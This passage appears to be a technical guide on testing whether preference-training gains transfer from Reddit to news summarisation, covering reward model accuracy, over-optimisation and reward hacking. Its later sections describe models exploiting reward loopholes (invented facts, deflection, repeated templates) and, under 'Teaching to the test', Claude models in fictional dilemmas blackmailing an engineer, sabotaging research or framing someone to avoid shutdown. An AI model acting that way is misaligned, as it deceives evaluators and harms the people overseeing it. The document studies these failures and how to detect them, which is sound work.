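| BeaverTails, harmful help (2026) | LLaMA 7B | Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 17.9% |
| DataAdvisor, harmful help (2026) | LLaMA 7B | Llama-3.1-70B | 2.4% | 2.0% |

Scores are not comparable across rows. DPO is clearly ahead in the first and third rows, and the methods are close in the other two. KTO's position is even less certain, because it was better than DPO for safety on OLMo-3-7B but much worse on LLaMA 7B.

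Hyperparameters could account for some of these differences. Janiak and colleagues trained PPO with a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's. Karouzos and colleagues did the reverse, according to their detailed list of settings, which may be one reason their DPO model improved so much on Reddit and their PPO model did not. However, they report conflicting values for DPO's learning rate (0.000001 and 0.00001) and PPO's KL coefficient (0.01 and 0.10).

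One setting per method is not enough for a fair comparison. It is better to train each method at several learning rates and penalty strengths, save checkpoints during training, and plot the gain on the target data (here, news) against the gain on the source data (Reddit). If DPO gains more on news than PPO at the same gain on Reddit, it transfers better. If the two curves overlap, any apparent difference in transfer came only from how far each method was trained.

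## Checking whether the reward model still works on the new data

A reward model that ranks Reddit summaries well may rank news summaries badly. If it does, it probably learned preferences that only suit Reddit, and a language model trained against it may have learned them too. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the target data is therefore a good first step toward finding out why a gain did not transfer.

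The result means different things for best-of-N and RLHF. Best-of-N uses the reward model on the target prompts, so ranking errors directly lower the quality of the output. In RLHF, the reward model scores responses only to source prompts during training and is not used afterwards. Its failure on news would suggest that it rewarded the wrong things during training, but the language model may still have learned something that works there.

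### Measuring accuracy

The tester collects pairs of answers to target prompts and asks people to choose the better answer in each pair. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻). Guessing would give 50%. Unlike raw reward scores, accuracy does not depend on the reward model using the same scale for both datasets.

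A reward model's accuracy can fall when the prompts change, or when the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, call these prompt shift and response shift. To test for response shift, the pairs should include answers from both the baseline and the trained model.

Detecting a small drop requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 76% to 72%, the tester needs about 1,900 pairs from each dataset.

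### Comparing accuracy with agreement between people

Because people disagree, even a perfect reward model would not match all their choices. The earlier formula for agreement between two labellers gives p, the probability that one labeller picks the better summary. If the reward model picks it with probability a, and its mistakes are independent of the labeller's, the two agree at a rate of

A = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p)

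The tester can then estimate the reward model's true accuracy:

a = (A − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

The table applies this to the 6.7B reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues on Reddit comparisons.

| Pairs of summaries | Two labellers agree | Reward model agrees with labeller | Estimated p (one labeller) | Estimated a (reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, SFT model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 82% | 81% |
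| Reddit, RLHF model | 60.4% | 62.3% | 73% | 77% |
| News, SFT model trained on news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 79% | 78% |

The reward model's agreement with labellers was three points lower on news than on Reddit summaries from the SFT model, but agreement between labellers was also four points lower. On both datasets, the reward model was about as good as one labeller. It matched the combined view of several labellers on 80% of news pairs, compared with 74.5% for a single labeller. These two figures have standard errors of six to seven points, so they don't show that the reward model was better.

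The main text reports 62.4% accuracy for the 1.3B reward model on news, but the appendix reports 64.8% and lists 62.4% as the accuracy of always choosing the longer summary. The figure in the main text is probably a copying mistake.

### Checking for a preference for length

On news, the larger reward model was only four points more accurate than always choosing the longer summary, compared with 13 points on Reddit. This could mean it mostly rewarded length on news.

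The published agreement rates are enough to check this. Let t be the share of pairs where the labeller prefers the longer summary, m the share where the reward model scores it higher, and A the share where the two agree. The share where both favour the longer summary is then (A + t + m − 1)/2. On news this is (0.665 + 0.624 + 0.647 − 1)/2, or 47% of all pairs. Dividing by t shows that the reward model matches the labeller in 75% of the pairs where the labeller preferred the longer summary. The same calculation for two labellers gives a human benchmark.

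| Labeller's choice | Reddit: reward model agrees | Reddit: second labeller agrees | News: reward model agrees | News: second labeller agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer summary | 76% | 74% | 75% | 73% |
| Shorter summary | 61% | 66% | 52% | 56% |

When a labeller preferred the shorter news summary, the reward model agreed 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and a second labeller would have agreed about 56% of the time. On both datasets, the reward model's agreement rate was four to five percentage points below that of a second labeller, so its bias towards length was not clearly worse on news. These comparisons are approximate because the published rates do not all come from exactly the same pairs of summaries.

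Stiennon and colleagues found the same bias more directly by asking labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, the 6.7B reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time.

Some checks need no human labels. One compares a summary with a copy in which the people's roles are swapped. On Reddit posts, the reward model preferred the original summary 97% of the time, but it preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58% of the time. A tester could easily repeat both checks on news articles.

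All the pairs used to measure accuracy on news came from the model fine-tuned on news, whose summaries are much longer than those of the Reddit-trained RLHF model. A reward model could rank the longer summaries well and still rank the shorter ones poorly.

### What equal gaps for SFT and best-of-16 can show

Kirk and colleagues trained a reward model based on LLaMA 7B on the same Reddit comparisons. It was 75.8% accurate on Reddit and 71.6% accurate on news. Annotators also agree less often on news (about 66%, compared with 70% on Reddit), so Kirk and colleagues consider it plausible that the reward model did not really get worse.

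Their results for GPT-4 support this. When they used it to label the same pairs, it agreed with people on 71.7% of the Reddit pairs and 65.5% of the news pairs. They had not trained GPT-4 on the Reddit preferences, so its six-point drop suggests that the news pairs were harder to judge. Adding an outside judge as a control takes little extra work.

They also found that best-of-16 and SFT dropped by the same amount on news. If the reward model had also become worse, they argue, best-of-16 would have dropped more than SFT. They conclude that the whole drop came from the SFT model.

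To test this argument, let the selection gain be the improvement from using the reward model's choice of 16 summaries instead of an ordinary SFT summary. Then

gap(best-of-16) − gap(SFT) = selection gain on source − selection gain on target

Equal gaps therefore mean equal selection gains. But the selection gain also depends on how much the 16 summaries differ in quality. If reward and quality are roughly normally distributed,

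selection gain ≈ 1.77 · ρ · σ

where ρ is the correlation between reward and quality among summaries of one document, and σ is the standard deviation of their quality. (The average highest value among 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77.) With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the gain is 0.88. With ρ = 0.4 and σ = 1.25, it is also 0.88. The reward model could therefore have become less reliable on news without changing the gap, provided that the SFT model's news summaries varied more in quality.

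Gains in win rate are also hard to compare when the starting rates differ. In a small comparison of GPT-4's judgments with people's, GPT-4 gave the SFT model a win rate of 40% on Reddit and 8% on news. Under the logistic formula, an increase from 8% to 18% takes more than twice as much extra quality as one from 40% to 50%. If selection raised both win rates by the same number of percentage points, the reward model could therefore have helped more on news.

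The same check casts doubt on the size of the SFT model's drop. People gave the model 40% on Reddit and 30% on news, a drop of 10 points, compared with 32 points when GPT-4 was the judge. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 25 documents per dataset, but using GPT-4 as the judge may have caused much of the drop that the argument is meant to explain.

Equal gaps therefore do not show that the SFT model caused the whole loss. The 71.6% accuracy is better evidence that the reward model was not the main problem. A more direct test would have an independent scorer grade all 16 summaries of each document, then compare the reward model's choice with the average summary and the best one. If the reward model's choices captured 60% of the possible improvement from average to best on Reddit but only 30% on news, the reward model would be less useful on news.

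### The reward implied by a DPO model

A DPO model implies a reward for every answer, given by the term β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] in the DPO loss. The tester can run the DPO model and its reference model on both answers in a pair, calculate each answer's reward, and check which is higher. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO generalises to new data as well as training with an explicit reward model.

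Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training data, the results were:

| Type of reward | Accuracy on source data | Accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
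| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit reward model | 76.6% | 66.3% |

On source data, the explicit reward model won 52% of the comparisons with the implicit reward, so the two were about equal. On the other datasets, it won over 90%. Across five kinds of shift, including two more controlled ones, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. The averages in the table indicate that the 3% is the shortfall compared with the explicit reward model. The total loss was much larger, and the explicit reward model also lost about ten points.

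Accuracy on the source data could lead a tester to choose the wrong reward model. With Gemma-7B trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate on the source data but 2.0 points less accurate on other datasets. But when Gemma-2B was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was about one point more accurate on two of the five other datasets.

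One controlled test, using Gemma-2B, moved from Reddit summaries to news summaries. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one on both CNN and Daily Mail articles. It also did worse when the prompts stayed the same but Llama-3-8B wrote the answers.

The difference affects training when a model uses the reward to label its own new answers. In iterative DPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and DPO trains it on pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward answers. Two rounds raised a DPO model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

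A DPO model with low implicit accuracy on new data may still write good answers, because ranking two given answers is a different task from writing one. DPO's news summaries matched or beat PPO's in the direct comparisons. Low accuracy is a reason to investigate a DPO model, but its outputs still need scoring.

### Reward models trained on a weaker model's labels

Human labels are expensive, and people cannot always judge difficult answers reliably. One proposed solution is weak-to-strong training, where a small model labels the data for a larger one. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models trained this way work on other preference datasets.

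They used three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. For each source dataset, the procedure was as follows:

1. A small teacher, either a 1B Llama model or a 1.7B Qwen model, learned from half of the training pairs with their original labels.
2. The teacher labelled the other half, giving each pair a probability that one answer was better.
3. An 8B student from the same model family learned from those probabilities.
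4. For comparison, another 8B model learned from the original labels.

(*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which the weak model's scores only decide which answer counts as better, so the strong model never learns how confident the weak one was.)

On source data, the students' average accuracy was 1.01 points below that of the 8B models trained on original labels, but on the other datasets it was 6.37 points below. Testing only on source data would have made the weak labels look almost as good as the originals.

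But the weak labels caused only 1.15 of the 6.37 points. The other 5.22 points remained even when an 8B model was trained on the source data's original labels. Most of the failure therefore came from moving between datasets, so better labels for the same source data would not have prevented it.

The results again depend on the choice of baseline. On average, the students scored 1.2 points higher than their teachers on source data and 2.4 points higher on the other datasets, but the gains varied widely. The Llama student trained on UltraFeedback gained 1.7 points on source data, 5.8 on HelpSteer3 and only 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

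Percentages of the possible gain were even less reliable. On the source data, a variant that encouraged confident predictions recovered 1,537.5% of the difference between the Qwen teacher and the 8B model trained on original labels. The percentage was so high because that difference was less than a tenth of a point. On another harmlessness dataset, the same variant scored 0.39 points below the teacher.

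Le and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning pulls the student's internal representations towards features that are useful only on the source data, at the expense of more general ones from pretraining. Their remedy, Anchor, adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = preference loss + λ · (distance from the pretrained model's representations)

The distance is the average squared difference between the student's final-layer activations and those of a frozen copy, taken over the answer tokens. Anchor reduced the shortfall on other datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points, and the part of it due to weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23.

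This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because prompts, answer styles and annotators all changed between datasets. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the change in representations may not be the only cause. Anchor also failed in some cases. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 remained 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and changing the penalty strength or the layer did not fix this.

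### What theory guarantees

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a limit on how far a model trained with RLHF can fall short of the best possible one. Ignoring logarithmic factors,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ C / √n

where J is the average reward minus the KL penalty, π* is the best model, π is the trained model, n is the number of training prompts and C is a constant. Four times as many prompts would halve the limit.

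The proof assumes that the reward is linear:

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + θ₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Each φ is a fixed numerical feature of the prompt and answer, and each θ is the weight on that feature. The proof also assumes coverage, meaning that the features of any answer are a combination of features that varied in training, plus a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

A new domain can easily break this condition. Suppose one feature measures clarity and another measures whether a summary attributes claims to the right source. If attribution never varied in the Reddit summaries, training could not determine its weight, however many posts it used. The model might then judge Reddit summaries well but misjudge attribution in news summaries.

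The theorem covers only prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, so it offers no guarantee for news. Extending it to news would require assuming that the Reddit data covers the features that matter there, which is what a transfer test is meant to check. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards are available, so it doesn't account for errors in the reward model.

Even on familiar data, the result is far from practical use. The proof keeps the same 1/√n rate for stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt at a time, by running it for n⁴ steps, or a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. The experiments are simulations with 24 or 32 features. Li, Yi and colleagues warn that the linear assumption may not capture the risks when human preferences are more complex.

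### What to do with the result

- If the reward model is about as accurate as a person on both datasets, it is probably not the cause of the lost gain. Run best-of-N on target prompts and grade the results with an independent scorer. If best-of-N beats the SFT model but the RLHF model does not, the next thing to examine is the RLHF training.
- If accuracy falls well below the human level only on the target data, do not use the reward model to select or filter target outputs. Sort its mistakes by length, topic and type of error to find out what it learned wrongly, then collect target preferences that cover those cases.
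- If people barely agree on the target pairs, clarify their instructions and use more raters per pair. Until agreement improves, the test cannot distinguish a poor reward model from noisy labels.
- If accuracy is low on source data too, check the source gain with human ratings before studying transfer.
- If the reward model ranks the SFT model's outputs well but not the trained model's, the problem may be over-optimisation, even if the prompts are familiar.
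- For a DPO model, train an explicit reward model on the same preference data. If it ranks target pairs well and the implicit reward does not, the data contain useful information that DPO failed to learn, and iterative DPO with the explicit reward model is worth trying. If both rank the pairs badly, the source preferences probably do not cover what matters on the target data.

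## Checking whether training overfitted the feedback

Training against a reward model can lead to undesirable behaviour in a language model even when the reward model passes accuracy tests on both source and target data. This can happen because those tests cover a fixed set of answers, whereas training keeps generating new ones and favours those with the highest scores, including any that the reward model overrates.

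### How rare mistakes become common

Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in every 1,000 is bad but gets a very high score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so accuracy on fixed pairs barely falls. But if best-of-N draws 1,000 answers to each prompt, about 63% of prompts will have at least one of these bad answers, and the reward model will select it. PPO can have the same effect more gradually, because it makes a high-scoring answer more likely each time the model being trained produces one.

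*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead if the benchmark's prompts or answers differ much from those it scores during training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, but scored a description of a tornado highest among 100. The small model's score for the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the score from a much larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement, fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

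Equally accurate reward models can also encourage different flaws. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models against two equally accurate reward models, neither of which checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and in 97% to 100% of test questions, models trained against it invented facts about things that don't exist. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and models trained against it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. Between 41% and 66% of the increase in reward had no matching increase in quality.

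### Quality rises, then falls

To measure this effect, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, using PPO with different KL penalties. Labellers then compared the results with the human references. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted. Eventually, the model's reward and the labellers' preferences were negatively related.

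The models moved much further from the SFT model when the penalty strength β was lower. In three runs against that reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and 19.0. One over-optimised model reached 250. Its summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but in almost the same words every time: someone was "stubbornly" doing something, this was "negatively effecting" something else, and the summary ended with "pls halp". The final 6.7B model, which did very well on news, had a KL divergence of only 14.

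### The formulas for over-optimisation

Tracing such a curve with human labels is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

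best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly it fades. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. Both α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

For best-of-N with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. This is a KL divergence of d² = 4, which corresponds to about 150 answers per prompt.

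| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 answers. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20. At a KL divergence of 250, the score is −1.65, well below the untrained model's score.

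Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random errors in the reward model would not produce the fall. If the reward is quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, an extra point of reward brings on average

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. With half as much variance in the noise as in the quality, two thirds of each point is real. Quality would therefore keep rising, though more slowly than the reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may continue to favour length long after extra words stop helping.

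Some of their other results are useful for planning a test:

- Larger reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.
- Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a larger language model was no safer.
- The KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though this result may depend on the training settings.
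- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two.

But the gold model is only a substitute for people. In the riddle example, it gave a slightly higher score to an answer about potholes than to the sponge answer.

### DPO and more recent work

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human reference summaries. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected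 answers, was the least affected. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to over-optimise almost immediately.

With weak penalties, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and got worse during the rest of the first pass. A comparison that tests DPO only at the end of training may therefore miss its best model.

The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the fit doesn't show that DPO and PPO fail for the same reason. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward was not clearly related to the quality of the summaries.

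More preference data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under a simplified model the improvement is at most

σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They recommend increasing K in line with log(pM). If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

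Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score followed √log M closely, but they increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from more comparisons and how much from more varied prompts. They also reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a language model.

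The term p is relevant to transfer because it represents how far comparisons on one prompt help with another. With 100,000 comparisons, lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces log(pM) from 6.9 to 4.6. By analogy, if the Reddit comparisons cover little of what matters in news, a model may need to stay closer to its starting point to do well on news. The recommendation does not directly give a setting for PPO, though. The successful models of Stiennon and colleagues had KL divergences of 14 and 18, both above 11.1, the logarithm of their 64,832 comparisons.

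Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the trained model's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that k rounds would add β · d · log k to the final score, assuming that α and β stay the same. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

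These experiments took their training and test prompts from the same kind of data, so they don't show whether quality peaks earlier on new data. A tester can find out with the same kind of runs as for comparing methods, using several penalty strengths and saved checkpoints:

1. Include some checkpoints from the first quarter of training.
2. At each checkpoint, measure the KL divergence, the reward and an independent score on held-out source prompts and on target prompts.
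3. Plot both scores against the KL divergence, separately for source and target.
4. If the independent score peaks earlier on the target data, use an earlier checkpoint. Test it on fresh target data, because the first set influenced the choice.

### Shortcuts to look for

**Longer summaries.** To check how far DPO had learned to favour length, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted a simple regression to each model's outputs on held-out prompts:

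log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = γ · (length of y) + error

The more of the variation in the regression's dependent variable that length explains, the more the model relies on length. Length explained more of the variation for smaller models and for those held closer to the starting model. A tester can run the regression on source and target outputs, and for PPO can use the reward model's score as the dependent variable. Another simple test is to include some documents of only two or three sentences, since a model that has learned to write long summaries will pad its summaries of them.

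Comparing summaries of equal length may not remove every shortcut the models learned, because the models still over-optimised when the researchers added a length penalty to DPO.

**Copying.** The "smart copiers" of Ziegler and colleagues learned this habit from human feedback. To test for it, compare the share of copied word pairs before and after preference training. Stiennon and colleagues' figures give different answers for their two model sizes:

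| Model | Copied word pairs, Reddit | Copied word pairs, news |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, SFT | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| 1.3B, RLHF | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| 6.7B, SFT | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B, RLHF | 46.0% | 51.2% |

RLHF made the smaller model copy more on Reddit, and this increase carried over to news. It made the larger model copy less on both.

A high share of copied text isn't necessarily bad, so the tester also needs to check whether the model copies the right sentences. One way is to put an irrelevant but fluent sentence at the start of each article, move the main point to the middle, and see which of the two appears in the summary.

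It also helps to evaluate the model with raters from outside the group that labelled its training data. Ziegler and colleagues call using the same group for both "perilous", because the model may have learned that group's particular habits. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time.

A detoxified model can avoid offence by changing the subject or writing something too vague to offend. The deflected questions in Wang and colleagues' experiment are a similar failure, although that experiment did not test detoxification. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. An easy check for this is to add an apology to harmless answers and see whether their scores rise.

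The tester can show a judge one of the language model's continuations and four prompts, and ask which prompt it belongs to. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. If the judge's success rate falls from 80% before detoxification to 50% after it, the text has become more generic. Some prompts should require a good continuation to deal with something unpleasant, such as a story about a school bully. Raters can then check whether the bully is still in the story.

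The summaries ending in "pls halp" are an extreme case of a fixed template. The tester can find milder cases by counting repeated openings and endings in the baseline's and the trained model's outputs on both datasets. A phrase that appears in 1% of the baseline's summaries and 20% of the trained model's needs investigating, even if summaries containing it score highly. It may come from the SFT data instead of the reward.

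These tests only find shortcuts that someone has thought of. To discover others, Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, leave the model's weights unchanged and use an optimiser to repeatedly rewrite its instructions to increase the reward. When the reward has a loophole, the resulting instructions often describe in plain language how to exploit it. Removing these unwanted instructions improved the model's behaviour while keeping the legitimate gains. A tester could apply this method to a summarisation reward before training and look for instructions such as "end with a request for advice".

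### Finding the cause of a loss

Scores can fall on new data even if training didn't overfit the feedback. The reward model may have learned the wrong preferences, or the language model may have learned a useful behaviour that appears only on source prompts. The language model may also have lost an older skill. The target data may require a different kind of answer, or the scorer may be less reliable on that data. Comparing the reward with an independent score on both datasets narrows down the possible causes.

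In the table, "up" means higher than the baseline on the same prompts, and "not up" means unchanged or lower.

| Reward, source | Independent score, source | Reward, target | Independent score, target | Most likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Up | The gain transferred, or both scorers share a flaw | Human ratings and the shortcut tests |
| Up | Up | Up | Not up | The reward model overrates these outputs on the target data | Its accuracy on the trained model's target outputs |
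| Up | Up | Not up | Not up | The model does not apply what it learned to the target data | A target closer to the source, and different instructions |
| Up | Up | Not up | Up | The model improved in a way the reward model does not recognise on the target data | Human ratings of the pairs on which the scorers disagree |
| Up | Not up | Up | Not up | Over-optimisation | Earlier checkpoints and stronger penalties |
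| Up | Not up | Any | Up | The learned behaviour suits the target better, or one scorer is wrong | Human ratings on both datasets |
| Not up | Not up | Any | Any | Training failed on the source data, so there is no gain to transfer | Training settings and other seeds |

For DPO, this table needs a separate reward model trained on the same preference data, because DPO's implicit reward would always be "up". The implicit reward's average over the trained model's outputs is β times that model's KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative, while its average over the reference model's outputs is never positive.

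The first row is the easiest to misread. If the reward model and the judge both give higher scores to confident, specific details without comparing them with the article, a model that invents such details will improve on every score, for both Reddit and news. To detect this, someone has to check the facts against the documents, or the tester has to use questions with known answers.

Using a judge from a different model family may help less than expected. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model scored language models from its own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but this advantage did not grow with training. It therefore cancels out when the tester compares a trained model with its own baseline, while a shared failure to check facts remains.

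### When training on one dataset destroys performance on another

In the case shown in the third row of the table, the language model may still have the skill it needs but no longer use it on the target data. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that behaves this way in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

In one experiment, researchers made two copies of each multiple-choice science question, one beginning "Distribution: A" and the other "Distribution: B". They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on examples of two characters. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the opposite. After training, the model replied as each character about half the time.

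The next stage was reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. The model received a reward for correct answers, whichever name it gave. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| Questions | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Label A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Label B | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The questions were otherwise identical, so they were no harder, and the model could still answer them. Training had made it reply as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses under label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

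A mixture of behaviours explains the result. If π₁ is Alice and π₂ is Bob, the model is roughly

π(y|x) = w₁ π₁(y|x) + w₂ π₂(y|x)

Bob earned nothing on label A, so training moved w₁ towards 1 and w₂ towards 0 without having to change what either character does. Accuracy on label A should then roughly double. It rose by less in the main experiment because the researchers always took the model's most likely answer, which exaggerated small initial differences between the two characters. In a preliminary run with ordinary sampling, it doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

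The effect also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two different question datasets. In another version, the labels were years. The model learned to answer questions from 2025 after training on that year, and questions from 2026 after another round of training, but its accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero.

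An artificial construction like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The researchers deliberately taught the model to refuse under one label, and nobody did the equivalent when training on Reddit summaries. Barzdukas and colleagues call their result an existence proof and do not expect natural failures to look much like it. Still, it shows that a model can improve at a task on source data while getting worse at the same task on target data.

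If a summariser does badly on news, the tester can change the instruction or supply the first few words of a good summary. If quality recovers, the model can still summarise news well, and training changed when it does so. More training on how to summarise may then be unnecessary.

### Teaching to the test

Training a model for a particular test can improve its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Teaching Claude Why* while trying to correct how Anthropic's Claude models behaved in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down.

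The researchers generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that avoided the unethical option. They also tried training data much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. The table shows how often each model misbehaved on the test.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
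| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows did about equally well on the test, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did better on those audits, with about one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set of dilemmas. A developer who trained a model on the dilemmas would no longer be able to use the test to detect misbehaviour that remained in other situations.

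The quality of the answers mattered as much as the choice of prompts. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it explained why some actions are better than others. Their evidence fits this explanation, but the rewriting could also have improved the answers in other ways.

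Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although none of this data was written to resemble the test. In another experiment, with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding varied instructions and descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety training also improved results on the test slightly.

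All this evidence comes from one company, which designed both the training data and the audits, and mostly from small and medium-sized models. It also concerns ethical behaviour, so the same training method may not work for summaries. But the experiment is easy to adapt. A tester could train one model on preferred Reddit summaries and another on the same summaries with explanations of what makes them good, then compare the two on news. The tester should keep at least one target dataset out of every decision about training, including which examples to write.

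## Adapting a model to the new data and testing it again

When a gain does not transfer, researchers can adapt the model by also training it on the target data. Karouzos and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on news from 36% to 83% this way, without any human preferences for news, but the summaries became much more similar to each other. Once a model has trained on news articles, its next transfer test must use a different dataset.

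### SFT on target examples

The simplest adaptation is SFT on example answers from the target domain. This needs no preference labels, and news datasets already contain a human-written summary of each article to train on. SFT can use target examples alone or mix them with source examples, and preference training on the source data can follow.

The table shows Llama's win rates on news. The preference data came from Reddit in the first three columns of results. In the last column, the SFT and preference data were both synthetic news data, made by the pseudo-labelling method described below.

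| Training | SFT on Reddit | SFT on Reddit and news | SFT on news | Pseudo-labelled news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.1% | 57.3% | 54.9% | 83.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 58.1% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 78.5% |
| SFT, then KTO | 51.1% | 55.4% | 56.4% | 83.0% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 35.3% | 57.0% | 57.1% | 82.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 58.8% | 60.7% | 63.1% | 80.2% |

Without synthetic data, SFT on both datasets followed by DPO on Reddit worked best. Its win rate on Reddit was still 87.7%, close to the 89.9% from training on Reddit alone. SFT on news alone followed by the same DPO stage did worse on both datasets than no adaptation.

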